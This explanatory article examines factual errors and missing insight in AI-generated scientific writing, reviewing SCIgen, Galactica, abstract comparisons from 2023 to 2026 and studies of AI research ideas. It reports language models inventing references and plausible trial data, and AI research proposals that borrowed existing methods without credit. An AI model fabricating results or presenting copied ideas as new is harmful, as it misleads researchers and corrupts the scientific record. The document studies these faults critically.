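# Factual errors and missing insight in AI-generated scientific writing, and the risk to the scientific record

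## How AI-written text enters the scientific record

AI-generated scientific writing is research text, from an abstract to a full article, whose wording and content come mainly from a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Since 2023, researchers have reported two recurring faults in such writing. It contains factual errors, ranging from muddled details to references to works that do not exist, and it often lacks insight, meaning specific, supported claims that would tell an expert something new. An error in one paper can spread because later research relies on earlier papers. Models have improved greatly since the first studies, so findings from 2023 may not apply to newer models.

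### Predicting the next word

Given some opening words, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the rest over other words. To write text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the opening and computes new probabilities for the longer string. Once it has drawn "all", the likeliest next word is "the", at 0.77. The loop runs until the program draws a special end marker. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

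The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict each token in billions of tokens of ordinary text, and after every miss they adjust the numbers inside it to make the correct token more likely. The model picks up a good deal of knowledge this way, since reliably continuing "The square root of 4 is" requires putting a high probability on "2". Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, raises the probability of answers that human or machine raters prefer, and rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model still answers questions by continuing text. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the word "Charles" is probable, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is probable.

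No step in this basic loop checks whether a sentence is true, so a false statement that resembles many true ones can be a very probable continuation. The later training helps, but raters do not always prefer the truth. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup includes the claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods "smoothies". Researchers call it hallucination when a model generates false text, especially when it invents people or facts. Jurafsky and Martin add that models often use very certain language when they are wrong, so the tone of a passage is a poor guide to its accuracy.

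Research on generated text also makes frequent use of perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a particular model. It is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, adjusted for length. For a text W of N words:

perplexity(W) = P(W)^(−1/N)

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it as well as on the text itself. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the text "red red red red blue" in a language with only three words, all colours. Under a model that gives each colour a probability of one third, the text has a perplexity of 3, equivalent to a choice between three equally likely words at every step. Under a second model, which gives red a probability of 0.8 and blue 0.1, the text has a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.041, and a perplexity of 1.89.

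Text made of probable words tends to have low perplexity, so early detectors of machine writing used this measure. *AI vs. Human* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPTZero relied mainly on it. But low perplexity only means that a text is predictable, so a platitude scores low whether or not it is true.

### What the human supplies

Papers described as "written with AI" differ widely in how much the AI contributed. In the lightest use, a model polishes text that a person has already written, correcting the grammar or rephrasing awkward sentences. The researcher supplies the study, the claims, the references and a full first draft. Ma and colleagues consider this acceptable because it helps people who do not write in their first language. Polishing can still change a claim, for example by turning "may reduce" into "reduces", but the author can compare the result with the original.

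Drafting is a larger step, in which the model writes whole passages from a short instruction, such as a description of a well-known concept, a related-work section, or perhaps a new idea. Ma and colleagues generated abstracts for an experiment by giving OpenAI's GPT-3 a paper's title and some guidance on structure. The model had to fill in the rest, including findings it had no access to. In ordinary use, a researcher can paste in notes and results, which leaves the model less to fill in. Either way, the author mainly has to check and revise the draft.

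*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystroke logs from 869 editing sessions. Participants with relevant expertise revised either the original abstracts of 45 published computer science papers or AI-generated versions of them, and had an incentive to produce a version that independent reviewers would accept. Before editing, the AI versions made it clearer who does what within a sentence but were less coherent as a whole. Both differences remained after about 300 edit actions per session. Among editors with at least a master's degree, knowing that an abstract came from AI was associated with less restructuring and more replacement of phrases. These results make it doubtful that a round of editing turns an AI-generated draft into the text a human would have written. The study measured properties of the language and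 did not check facts, so it cannot show whether editors catch errors.

In the most automated case, an AI agent carries out a study and writes it up. An agent is a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator. The technical change is fairly small, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Developers add actions to the model's possible outputs, and the result of each action is returned as text for the model to continue from. In a common design called ReAct, the model produces some reasoning, takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats the cycle. In the textbook's example, a search for "Front Row" finds no page, so the model searches for "Front Row (software)" in the next cycle and gets the answer. If the tool runs code instead of searching, the same cycle can carry out a computational experiment and report on it. The human then supplies a topic or question,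 the tools and the computing budget, and decides whether to submit the result. There may be no human-written draft or human memory of the experiment to check the paper against.

### The record and its safeguards

The scientific record consists of the published papers, preprints, data and corrections that later research relies on. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before or without peer review.

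Preprint servers moderate submissions lightly. On arXiv, which serves mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, hundreds of volunteer experts check that a submission fits its subject area and is likely to interest professionals. According to the server's *Volunteer Moderators* page, these checks are quick, and a paper that looks acceptable is posted without any action by the moderator. In its *Moderation Policy*, SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, requires papers to be scholarly and "minimally informative", and warns that it does not evaluate them thoroughly. Such checks can keep out off-topic or empty text, but they are not meant to catch a wrong number in a paper that looks normal. The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section now relies on outside peer review for review articles, which language models have made easy to mass-produce.

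In peer review, an editor sends the manuscript to other experts in the field. They are supposed to judge whether the methods support the conclusions and whether the work adds anything, then recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. Reviewers seldom repeat the study, so they largely have to trust that the manuscript describes what the authors did.

After publication, the remedies are correction and retraction. Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors. Under COPE's guidance, as described in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, correction is for small errors that leave the conclusions standing and involve no misconduct. Retraction is for clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that someone has misrepresented them, for example through undisclosed use of AI. If the evidence is inconclusive,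 an editor can publish an expression of concern. Under COPE's earlier guidelines, in a copy distributed by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, retraction is mainly meant to correct the literature rather than punish authors, and it applies to honest error as well as fraud.

COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch for *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that COPE revised its retraction guidelines mainly because of "systematic problems" in peer review. She gave the example of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale. Correction and retraction also depend on somebody noticing the error first.

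### SCIgen and Galactica

Machine-written papers entered the scientific record well before language models could write good prose. In 2005 three MIT students, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, built SCIgen, which generates random computer science papers complete with graphs and citations. The students wrote its grammar by hand instead of having the program learn from text. The grammar is in effect a large set of sentence templates, and the program fills the slots with terms such as "Byzantine fault tolerance". On MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, they say their aim is to "maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

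Three MIT students submitted two computer-generated papers to a conference they suspected of having very low standards. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter". According to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, the conference accepted "Rooter" as a non-reviewed paper, so the case does not show a failure of peer review, although people often tell it that way.

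In 2014 publishers withdrew more than 120 papers generated by the program SCIgen. Gizmodo's *Over 120 Spoof Papers Withdrawn* quotes the abstract of one, whose stated aim was to disprove that "spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". That paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference whose website promised that every manuscript would be reviewed. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé, who detected SCIgen papers by searching for the program's characteristic vocabulary, told Nature that they were "quite easy to spot".

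In a later and more systematic search, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021) identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers and estimated a prevalence of 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences. Some of the papers had edited bibliographies with genuine references, which suggests that they were meant to inflate the citation counts of real work. Their share of the literature is tiny, but the response to them is more worrying. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the papers and silently removed 34. The other 197 were still available without a warning, and some were for sale. If publishers left up four out of five nonsensical papers, there is little reason to expect them to have done better with errors that only an expert would notice.

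Galactica produced errors of that second sort. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Galactica* as a language model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". The team at Meta AI trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers, and hoped it would write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles and find hidden connections between studies. It did well for its time on some technical tests, recalling 68.2% of a set of equations, compared with 49.0% for the GPT-3 of the time. The team also used it to suggest missing citations for their paper and to help write the abstract and conclusion.

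Meta took down its demo of Galactica on 17 November 2022, three days after putting it online. In its announcement, the team thanked users for their feedback but gave no reason for the withdrawal, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to the model's strong tendency to hallucinate or its underwhelming performance.

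Some output from the Galactica demo, such as a text on the benefits of eating crushed glass, was as absurd as anything from SCIgen, and no reader needs a safeguard against it. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, also requested explanations from their own fields. These used the right terms and tone but got details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. Anyone in the field can recognise a SCIgen sentence as nonsense, and software can find it with a list of telltale words. A fluent account of an algorithm that includes one step from a related algorithm passes an ordinary reading, because finding the mistake requires knowing the algorithm or looking it up. Snoswell and Burgess concluded that if users must be experts to check such explanations, the tool has no use as an explainer.

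A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, partly defended the model in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. She called it a research project that people had mistaken for a product, and maintained that it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. She may well be right about the comparison. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers, the largest Galactica model scored 26%, ahead of two general models at 21% and 19%. But 26% is still low, and Taylor and colleagues sensibly inferred that poor training data could not be the whole explanation, since theirs was carefully selected. They listed a way of verifying the model's output among the things still to be built.

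OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the demo closed. ChatGPT had the same weakness and far more users. Within months, Ma and colleagues compared generated abstracts with human-written ones and described errors that were "even subtler and harder to spot".

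## The 2023 comparison of generated and human-written abstracts

The comparison by Ma and colleagues is an early source for the claim that generated scientific text offers generalities instead of insight and contradicts what is known. They have strong evidence that generated abstracts differed from human ones in style, but much weaker evidence for these two faults, mostly because of how they produced the abstracts. The models they tested are also now several generations old.

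### How the comparison worked

Ma and colleagues collected the abstracts of 2,500 papers: 750 from a search for "covid-19" in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, 600 from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and 1,150 from the AI categories of arXiv. For each paper, they gave the title and a list of section headings, such as Background, Methods, Results and Conclusions, to text-davinci-003, the most powerful GPT-3 model available through an API at the time, and had it write a second abstract. They also collected a small sample from ChatGPT by hand.

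Two PhD students in computer science then judged 20 abstracts and 20 short encyclopedia entries, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. They rated each text on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine and wrote down their reasons. Their F1 score was 66% overall, with 75% on the abstracts and 57.5% on the encyclopedia entries.

F1 combines two measures of success. Precision is the share of a judge's "generated" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the generated texts that the judge catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

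F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ma and colleagues average this score over the human and generated texts, so random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix. The students did clearly better than chance on abstracts but hardly better on encyclopedia entries. However, the sample was very small, with two judges and 20 texts of each kind.

A cut-off on perplexity alone did far better. The team measured each abstract's perplexity with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, and classed every abstract below 2.6 as generated. This rule caught 94.9% of the generated abstracts, and 93.3% of the abstracts it flagged were in fact generated, for an F1 score of 94%. The method worked less well on encyclopedia entries, where a cut-off of 4.6 caught all 25 generated texts but also flagged 10 of the 25 human ones.

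Ma and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions to estimate the probability that a text was written by a human. Features of writing style alone, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words, gave an F1 score of 97%. The team also found that a neural detector relied mainly on words like "the", "of" and "in". The generated abstracts thus had a recognisable style, but high detection scores are not evidence of errors or a lack of originality, because an abstract can use "the" at an unusual rate and still be accurate and original.

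### What the conclusions rest on

Ma and colleagues concluded that human and generated texts have significantly different statistical distributions. They also concluded that generated text, especially in abstracts, lacks valuable insights and contains "nothing more than generalities", and that it has "a low external inconsistency with the real scientific knowledge world".

That last phrase must mean that generated text has low consistency with established knowledge, because the team blames the problem on the model's fixed training data and proposes letting the model look up papers. Read literally, the phrase means that generated text seldom conflicts with established knowledge. The paper's abstract is more favorable to the models, stating that AI has the potential to write scientific content as accurate as a human's, though a gap remains in depth and overall quality.

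The difference in distributions is well supported for these models. Nobody scored the 2,500 generated abstracts for insight, so the finding about insight rests mainly on the two students' judgements of a handful of abstracts, which they found vague and short on concrete motivations and methods.

The finding about established knowledge rests on a few case studies. In the main one, ChatGPT wrote an encyclopedia entry on natural language generation and supplied four references. Ma and colleagues judged two wrong and could not find the other two. One of the wrong references gave the correct authors, year, journal and volume of a real survey but altered its title. ChatGPT then reused all four references in a related-work section, where it credited one of the untraceable papers with arguing for combining several evaluation methods.

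The team seems to have wrongly corrected one of ChatGPT's references. ChatGPT cited a book by Reiter and Dale, but the team replaced it with a two-page journal article of the same title, which is probably a review of the book. Four references on one topic are also too few to establish an error rate, which requires much larger audits like those that came later.

The paper also reports that generated abstracts contradict themselves more than human ones, but there are good reasons to set this claim aside. A classifier, not a person, scored the contradictions, and it was trained on errors in generated news articles. The signs of the regression coefficients are also puzzling. Ma and colleagues say they coded human text as 1 and generated text as 0, so a negative coefficient should mark a feature as typical of generated text. But the coefficient for perplexity is −6.44, which would mean that the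 generated abstracts were less predictable than the human ones, and the perplexity test found the opposite. The coefficient for numerals is also negative, which would mean that the generated abstracts used more numbers even though they were supposedly vague.

Correlation between features can flip a coefficient's sign, but the team had removed the strongly correlated features. If the regression instead coded generated text as 1, both results make sense, and the self-contradiction coefficient of −5.37 would mean that generated abstracts contradicted themselves less than human-written ones.

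### The problem with writing from a title

The model was given only a title, so it had to either stay vague about the results or invent them. A human expert asked to write the abstract of an unseen paper would face the same choice. People who had done the research wrote the published abstracts, so the comparison mixes up the effect of who wrote the text with the effect of how much the writer knew about the study.

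The students could barely tell generated encyclopedia entries from human-written ones, perhaps partly because a short description of a well-known concept, unlike an abstract, takes no unpublished data. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the presence of Wikipedia in the training data, which let the model recall good text. Generality may also be less of a giveaway in an encyclopedia entry, which largely consists of generalities anyway. ChatGPT also did reasonably well when the team gave it the title and abstract of a medical AI paper and asked for a review. Its points for and against did not contradict each other, and they supported its recommendation to accept the paper with minor revisions.

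Ma and colleagues also had GPT-3 polish 603 human-written abstracts while keeping their structure and content. The polished abstracts had about the same perplexity as human ones. This suggests that a model working from a real author's findings need not produce the predictable text that can identify generated writing. But the polished abstracts also kept much of the author's wording, and the test cannot show whether the the content or the wording explains the result.

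### Other comparisons from 2023

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same design for medical research in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*. They had ChatGPT write abstracts from the titles and journal names of 50 papers in five leading medical journals. The papers came out in late 2022 and ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so they could not have been in that data. Four members of the research team, who knew that some of the abstracts were generated, caught 68% of the generated ones and correctly recognised 86% of the originals. They said the abstracts they suspected were superficial and vague.

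The generated abstracts also contained believable invented data. ChatGPT gave studies of hypertension many more patients than studies of rarer diseases such as monkeypox. Across the 50 pairs, the invented patient numbers correlated with the real ones at 0.76 on a logarithmic scale. The model had evidently learned what such studies usually look like. This makes the invented data more dangerous, because a reader is less likely to question a typical number than an absurd one.

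In Scientific American's *Research Summaries Written by AI Fool Scientists* (2023), Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford responded to the results with alarm, worrying that experts might be unable to determine what is true. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that it was "irrelevant" whether people could detect generated abstracts. He cared whether the tool could write an accurate and compelling one, and he thought it could not. Narayanan's question is the better one, but answering it requires giving the model the paper, which this test did not do.

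Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection*, came closer to measuring quality. They asked 12 data visualisation researchers to rate pairs of abstracts, one human-written and one generated, in 12 categories. The human-written abstracts averaged higher ratings in every category, and the difference was statistically significant in nine, including factuality and specificity. It was not significant for self-contradiction, which is another reason to doubt the regression result of Ma and colleagues. One participant complained that a title was about time-varying data while the abstract kept discussing something else.

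These ratings have the same weakness as the earlier studies, since ChatGPT and GPT-3 again received only a title. Some of the generated abstracts came from GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, which received only the first sentence of the original. The participants' low marks for specificity are to be expected, since the models had almost no information about the research.

Lozić and Štular (2023), in *ChatGPT v Bard v Bing v Claude 2 v Aria v human-expert*, avoided this problem by asking questions that a well-read person could answer from published work. In the summer of 2023 they asked six chatbots two questions, about the early medieval migration of the South Slavs and the settlement of the Alpine Slavs, and requested 500 words with references. About half of the text from the best chatbot, ChatGPT-4, was correct, and about one fifth was wrong or unverifiable. The rest was true but fell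 short of what an expert would write. All of ChatGPT-4's incorrect statements concerned the Alpine Slavs. The only recent research on them was Lozić and Štular's own 2022 paper, which was too new to be in the training data. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could search the web, and the Bing search engine ranked that paper just below the encyclopedias, but the chatbot drew almost entirely on Wikipedia.

Lozić and Štular also looked for original contributions and found them in at most 11% of any chatbot's text, compared with half of the human answer on the South Slavs and three quarters of the one on the Alpine Slavs. The most exciting idea came from ScholarAI, an add-on that supplied ChatGPT-4 with research papers. The idea linked the settlement of the Alpine Slavs to their religious beliefs, a connection Lozić and Štular had never seen anyone make, but the evidence for it concerned the Baltic Slavs,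 about 1,000 kilometres away.

This is better evidence of missing insight than a title-only abstract can provide, but it has two limits. The questions called for the accepted scientific explanation, which left little room for originality. The two authors also graded all the answers themselves, including the human ones, in a field where they had their own views.

### Giving the model the paper

The most direct way to test the title-only explanation is to let the model read the study. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) did this with 30 laboratory research papers from three journals. It gave ChatPDF, a tool built on GPT-3.5, each paper without its abstract. Eight senior researchers read the papers and then rated both versions of each abstract without knowing which was which. The generated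 abstracts averaged 4.72 out of 10 and the originals 8.09. Three of the 30 generated abstracts drew the wrong conclusion. The paper also describes an earlier study with full psychiatric papers, in which 6 of 20 conclusions were wrong.

In one of the journals, the generated abstracts averaged 59 words on results and 72 on conclusions, while the human-written abstracts averaged 85 and 41. The model was given the results but still wrote less about them, so a lack of information does not fully explain the poor abstracts of 2023. The difference suggests that the model has some tendency towards general statements.

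In the same study, Cheng and colleagues used the detector GPTZero to measure perplexity. The generated abstracts averaged between 48 and 61, depending on the journal, compared with 105 to 166 for the originals. (GPTZero's scale differs from SciBERT's.) The content of the generated abstracts also came from human researchers, but their perplexity was still low. The polished abstracts probably looked human because they kept the authors' words. Perplexity seems to depend on who chose the wording and is a poor guide to who supplied the findings.

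Newer models did not always do better. *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?* (2024) scored abstracts against an 18-item checklist of what a clinical trial abstract should report. The original abstracts covered 11.9 items on average, GPT-3.5's covered 7.9, and GPT-4's covered only 5.2. Four of GPT-4's abstracts described an unrelated study.

### Higher ratings for newer models

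By 2026, several studies had found that generated abstracts were rated at least as highly as human-written ones, but not all of the studies measured the same thing. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing* (Zhilisbayeva, Shokrpour and Parvizi, 2026), GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 wrote abstracts on 23 medical topics in May 2024. Three blinded reviewers rated both models' abstracts above the human-written ones for clarity, coherence, structure and language, and there was no significant difference in accuracy.

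The last result is less reassuring than it sounds because of how the team defined accuracy. The models had again been given only titles, and their abstracts counted as accurate if they were internally coherent and did not obviously conflict with medical knowledge. A plausible invented result could therefore earn full marks. The study does show that experienced readers can prefer the form of a generated abstract even when the model that wrote it had no access to the findings.

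Readability scores do not necessarily match how clear readers find a text. *Comparative analysis of text readability and writing styles* (2026) examined 300 texts and found a median Flesch Reading Ease score of 11.5 for AI-generated abstracts and 17.0 for human ones. Lower scores mean longer words and sentences, so by this measure the generated abstracts were harder to read.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, gave the full text of machine learning papers to Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They showed 69 readers with relevant training three versions of each abstract: the original, one the model had edited, and one it had written from the paper. Readers who had to guess identified a fully generated abstract correctly in only 3 of 33 judgements. One reader thought such an abstract was written by a well-educated researcher with a clear understanding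 of the problem. Another suspected a human abstract of being generated because it gave no results. Human abstracts are evidently vague often enough that vagueness is an unreliable clue.

The readers in this study rated the edited abstracts most favourably and the fully generated ones least, although many of the differences were small. Other work also suggests that models are good at improving existing text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer improved versions of scientific passages, mainly for clarity and excitement, but favoured the original in a substantial share of cases. Majumder and Lee (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, found that researchers who did not know the source of an abstract made fewer edits to generated abstracts than to human ones. They concluded that generated abstracts could become about as acceptable as human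 ones with minimal revision.

*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and uses much stronger models. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote abstracts of 15 urology studies. The models were given the text of the studies and told to use only the figures in it. Eight urologists correctly identified 49.3% of the generated abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They rated the quality of the human abstracts at 3.52 out of 5, Gemini's at 3.50, Claude's at 3.48 and GPT-5.5's at 3.21. Only GPT-5.5's rating was significantly lower. Ratings of credibility did not differ significantly.

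These averages warrant some caution because the urologists agreed very little about quality, and seven of the eight were still in specialist training. But Hack and colleagues cite a similar result from a national cardiology congress, where blinded ratings of generated and human-written abstracts were statistically indistinguishable.

In 2023, readers had complained that generated abstracts lacked specifics. The newer ones contained more numerical values than the human abstracts, which averaged 30. Claude's averaged 36, Gemini's 35 and GPT-5.5's 66, and GPT-5.5 may have lost marks for including too many. A misreported figure is easy to miss among 66 numbers, and Hack and colleagues did not check the abstracts against the papers.

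## What insight is, and why generated text tends to be general

Critics call generated text vague, unoriginal or lacking in insight. These are different faults, and a newer model's text can be free of one and still have the others. For example, an abstract with 66 numbers is specific, but an expert may still learn nothing worth knowing from it.

### Specificity, novelty, contribution and insight

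The more possibilities a statement rules out, the more specific it is. "The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points in women over 60" is more specific than "the drug affected patients," which fits almost any trial. A claim is new if it hasn't appeared in the published literature. A contribution is anything in a piece of work that other researchers can use, such as a claim, a dataset, or a careful repeat of an old experiment. An insight is a specific, supported claim that tells an expert something new and helps to explain or predict.

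Two examples show why the definition of insight needs all its parts. Suppose an abstract states that a drug cut deaths by 23%, when the trial found no effect. The claim is specific and new, but it is false and would mislead an expert who believed it. Or suppose someone counts the commas in a journal's 2019 volume and reports the total. The number is specific, true and almost certainly new, but it doesn't explain anything.

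A synthesis with no new results is harder to classify. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example, a human-written review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review reported no new observations of the weather, but it established that some articles use the term for a stream of air and others for the wider weather pattern, and that this has caused confusion. This is an insight because it is a specific, checkable claim about the literature that helps explain why researchers on the same topic can misunderstand each other. An accurate summary of the 102 articles, one after another, would be useful but would not be an insight.

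### What the measures miss

The most direct way to measure any of these qualities is to ask experts, but experts often disagree. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used half of their reviewers' ratings to pick the best and worst quarters of a set of research ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference where reviewers can see experimental results.

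Many teams save money by having a language model do the rating. The best AI judge that Si and colleagues tried matched the human ratings 53.3% of the time. *IdeaScientist* (2026) lists further problems, including judges that favour their own output or reward style. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges' ratings change with the order in which texts appear.

Another approach measures overlap with earlier work. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated research ideas, retrieves related papers, computes how similar they are to the idea, and converts low similarity into a high novelty score:

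novelty = 0.7 × (score based on dissimilarity) + 0.3 × (a language model's own estimate)

A senseless idea does not resemble earlier papers either, so this measure can rate it as original. It can also rate a reworded old idea as original if the search fails to find the source.

Judging an idea by its later success avoids some of these problems. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compares an idea with papers published after a cut-off date and gives it the score of the highest-scoring paper that closely matches it. Citations make up 60% of a paper's score and publication at a top venue 40%. An idea that matches no paper scores zero, even if it would have opened a direction that nobody pursued. Carrying out the idea is a more direct test, but *IdeaScientist* points out that this is expensive and that the result depends on the implementers' skill as well as the idea's quality.

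### Writing about an unknown result

An invented example shows how vagueness and factual error are related. A model has to write the abstract for a trial of a new sepsis drug, given the title but not the result. Suppose 80% of similar trials report some improvement, 40% report a fall in deaths of 10% to 30%, and 2% report a fall that rounds to 23%. The model has learned these frequencies and has no other information about the result.

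Information theory measures how much a statement tells a reader by how improbable it was beforehand. A statement with probability p has an information content, in bits, of

I = −log₂(p)

The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. For the invented trial:

| Statement | Chance that it is true | Information, if true |
|---|---|---|
| The drug improved outcomes | 80% | 0.3 bits |
| The drug cut deaths by 10% to 30% | 40% | 1.3 bits |
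| The drug cut deaths by 23% | 2% | 5.6 bits |

Rearranging the formula gives p = 2^(−I), so for a model that has not seen the results, every extra bit halves the chance of being right. A safe statement tells the reader almost nothing, while a specific figure such as 23%, which carries 5.6 bits, is wrong 98 times out of 100. Vagueness and factual error both come from not knowing the result, so instructing the model to be more specific only replaces vague statements with false ones. A writer who has seen the results table can report the exact figure with almost no risk of error.

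The example uses the probability of a fact, whereas a language model computes the probability of words. The two can differ because "improved outcomes" and "led to better results" are different strings with much the same meaning. Perplexity has the same limitation. Its base-2 logarithm is the average information content per word, so an oddly phrased platitude can score high. Bits also measure specificity rather than insight, so the comma count contains many bits without being insightful.

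Which fault appears depends partly on how the sentence begins. After "the drug cut deaths by", nearly every probable continuation is a number, so the model will produce one whether or not it has learned the correct one. ChatGPT's believable patient numbers in the 2023 abstract studies fit this pattern.

### Why models lean towards the general

Missing information cannot be the only cause, because in 2023 a tool given the full papers still wrote less about results and more about conclusions than the human authors did in one of the journals tested. Training is a likely cause. Scientific prose is full of phrases that suit almost any paper, such as calls for further research, so a model learns to give them high probability. A surprising finding is by nature rare in the training text. The model can still state one if it is in the prompt, but the usual phrases remain probable.

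Later tuning towards raters' preferences may add to this tendency. A rater who cannot check a claim can still judge whether it reads well, so well-written general statements are a safe way to earn good ratings. Even experienced reviewers have preferred the form of generated abstracts whose results were entirely made up.

Jiang provides some indirect evidence for this. An AI judge rated 200 generated research ideas, and those it rated highly but that matched no later paper were typically "grand but vague", proposing "holistic frameworks" and "unified approaches". One of them, a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several agents, scored 8 out of 10. A model tuned on such ratings would presumably learn to produce more ideas like these. Jiang did not train one, so this mechanism is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

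The most relevant evidence on the effect of access to data comes from *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026). The study gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 three separate tasks for each of 152 papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation. The agent had to propose an idea from the paper's references, design experiments for the original idea, and write the paper from the original findings. Each output received a checklist score from 0 to 1 for how much of the original it recovered. The best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, the experimental plans 0.36 and the written papers 0.65.

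Some of this rise is built into the test, because the agent received more of the original paper at each stage. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean a bad idea, since the agent may have had a good idea that the original team did not. But within the first task, the agent was much better at identifying the field's problems than at working out how to address them. For the best ideas, it fully recovered 42% of the checklist items about the general problem and only 12% of those about the method.

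### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The 2024 study by Si and colleagues is the best-known challenge to the view that language models produce only platitudes. The team recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, who each proposed one new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the same topics. It read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal their source.

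The 79 reviewers, some of whom had also written ideas, rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three analyses. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked the ideas they submitted in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers' overall scores followed novelty and excitement closely and had almost no correlation with feasibility.

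Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing whether the ideas came from AI or humans. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

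| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They also ended up below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences are not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

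The reviewers' comments suggest why. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be, while reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had worked. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", performed little better than a simple request for empathy. Six other AI proposals called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of many languages, but the researchers replaced these with cheaper automatic scoring. Leaving out those six proposals did not change the result.

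Another explanation for the high novelty ratings is that the reviewers did not recognise old ideas. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 generated research documents, most of them from the program used in the 2024 study, and told them to look for copying. The experts judged that 18 of the 50 matched existing methods one to one or borrowed a large part of them without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied, who confirmed 12 of the 50 documents (24%) as cases of copying. Most of the other six were unconfirmed because those researchers could not be reached. The confirmed cases included two of the four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published.

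The program's own check for copying, which searched for similar papers and had a language model compare them with each proposal, removed only about 1% of proposals. The 24% figure is still hard to interpret, because people also reinvent existing methods and the experts did not examine any human proposals with the same suspicion. A match means that the idea was not new, though it does not prove that the model copied it.

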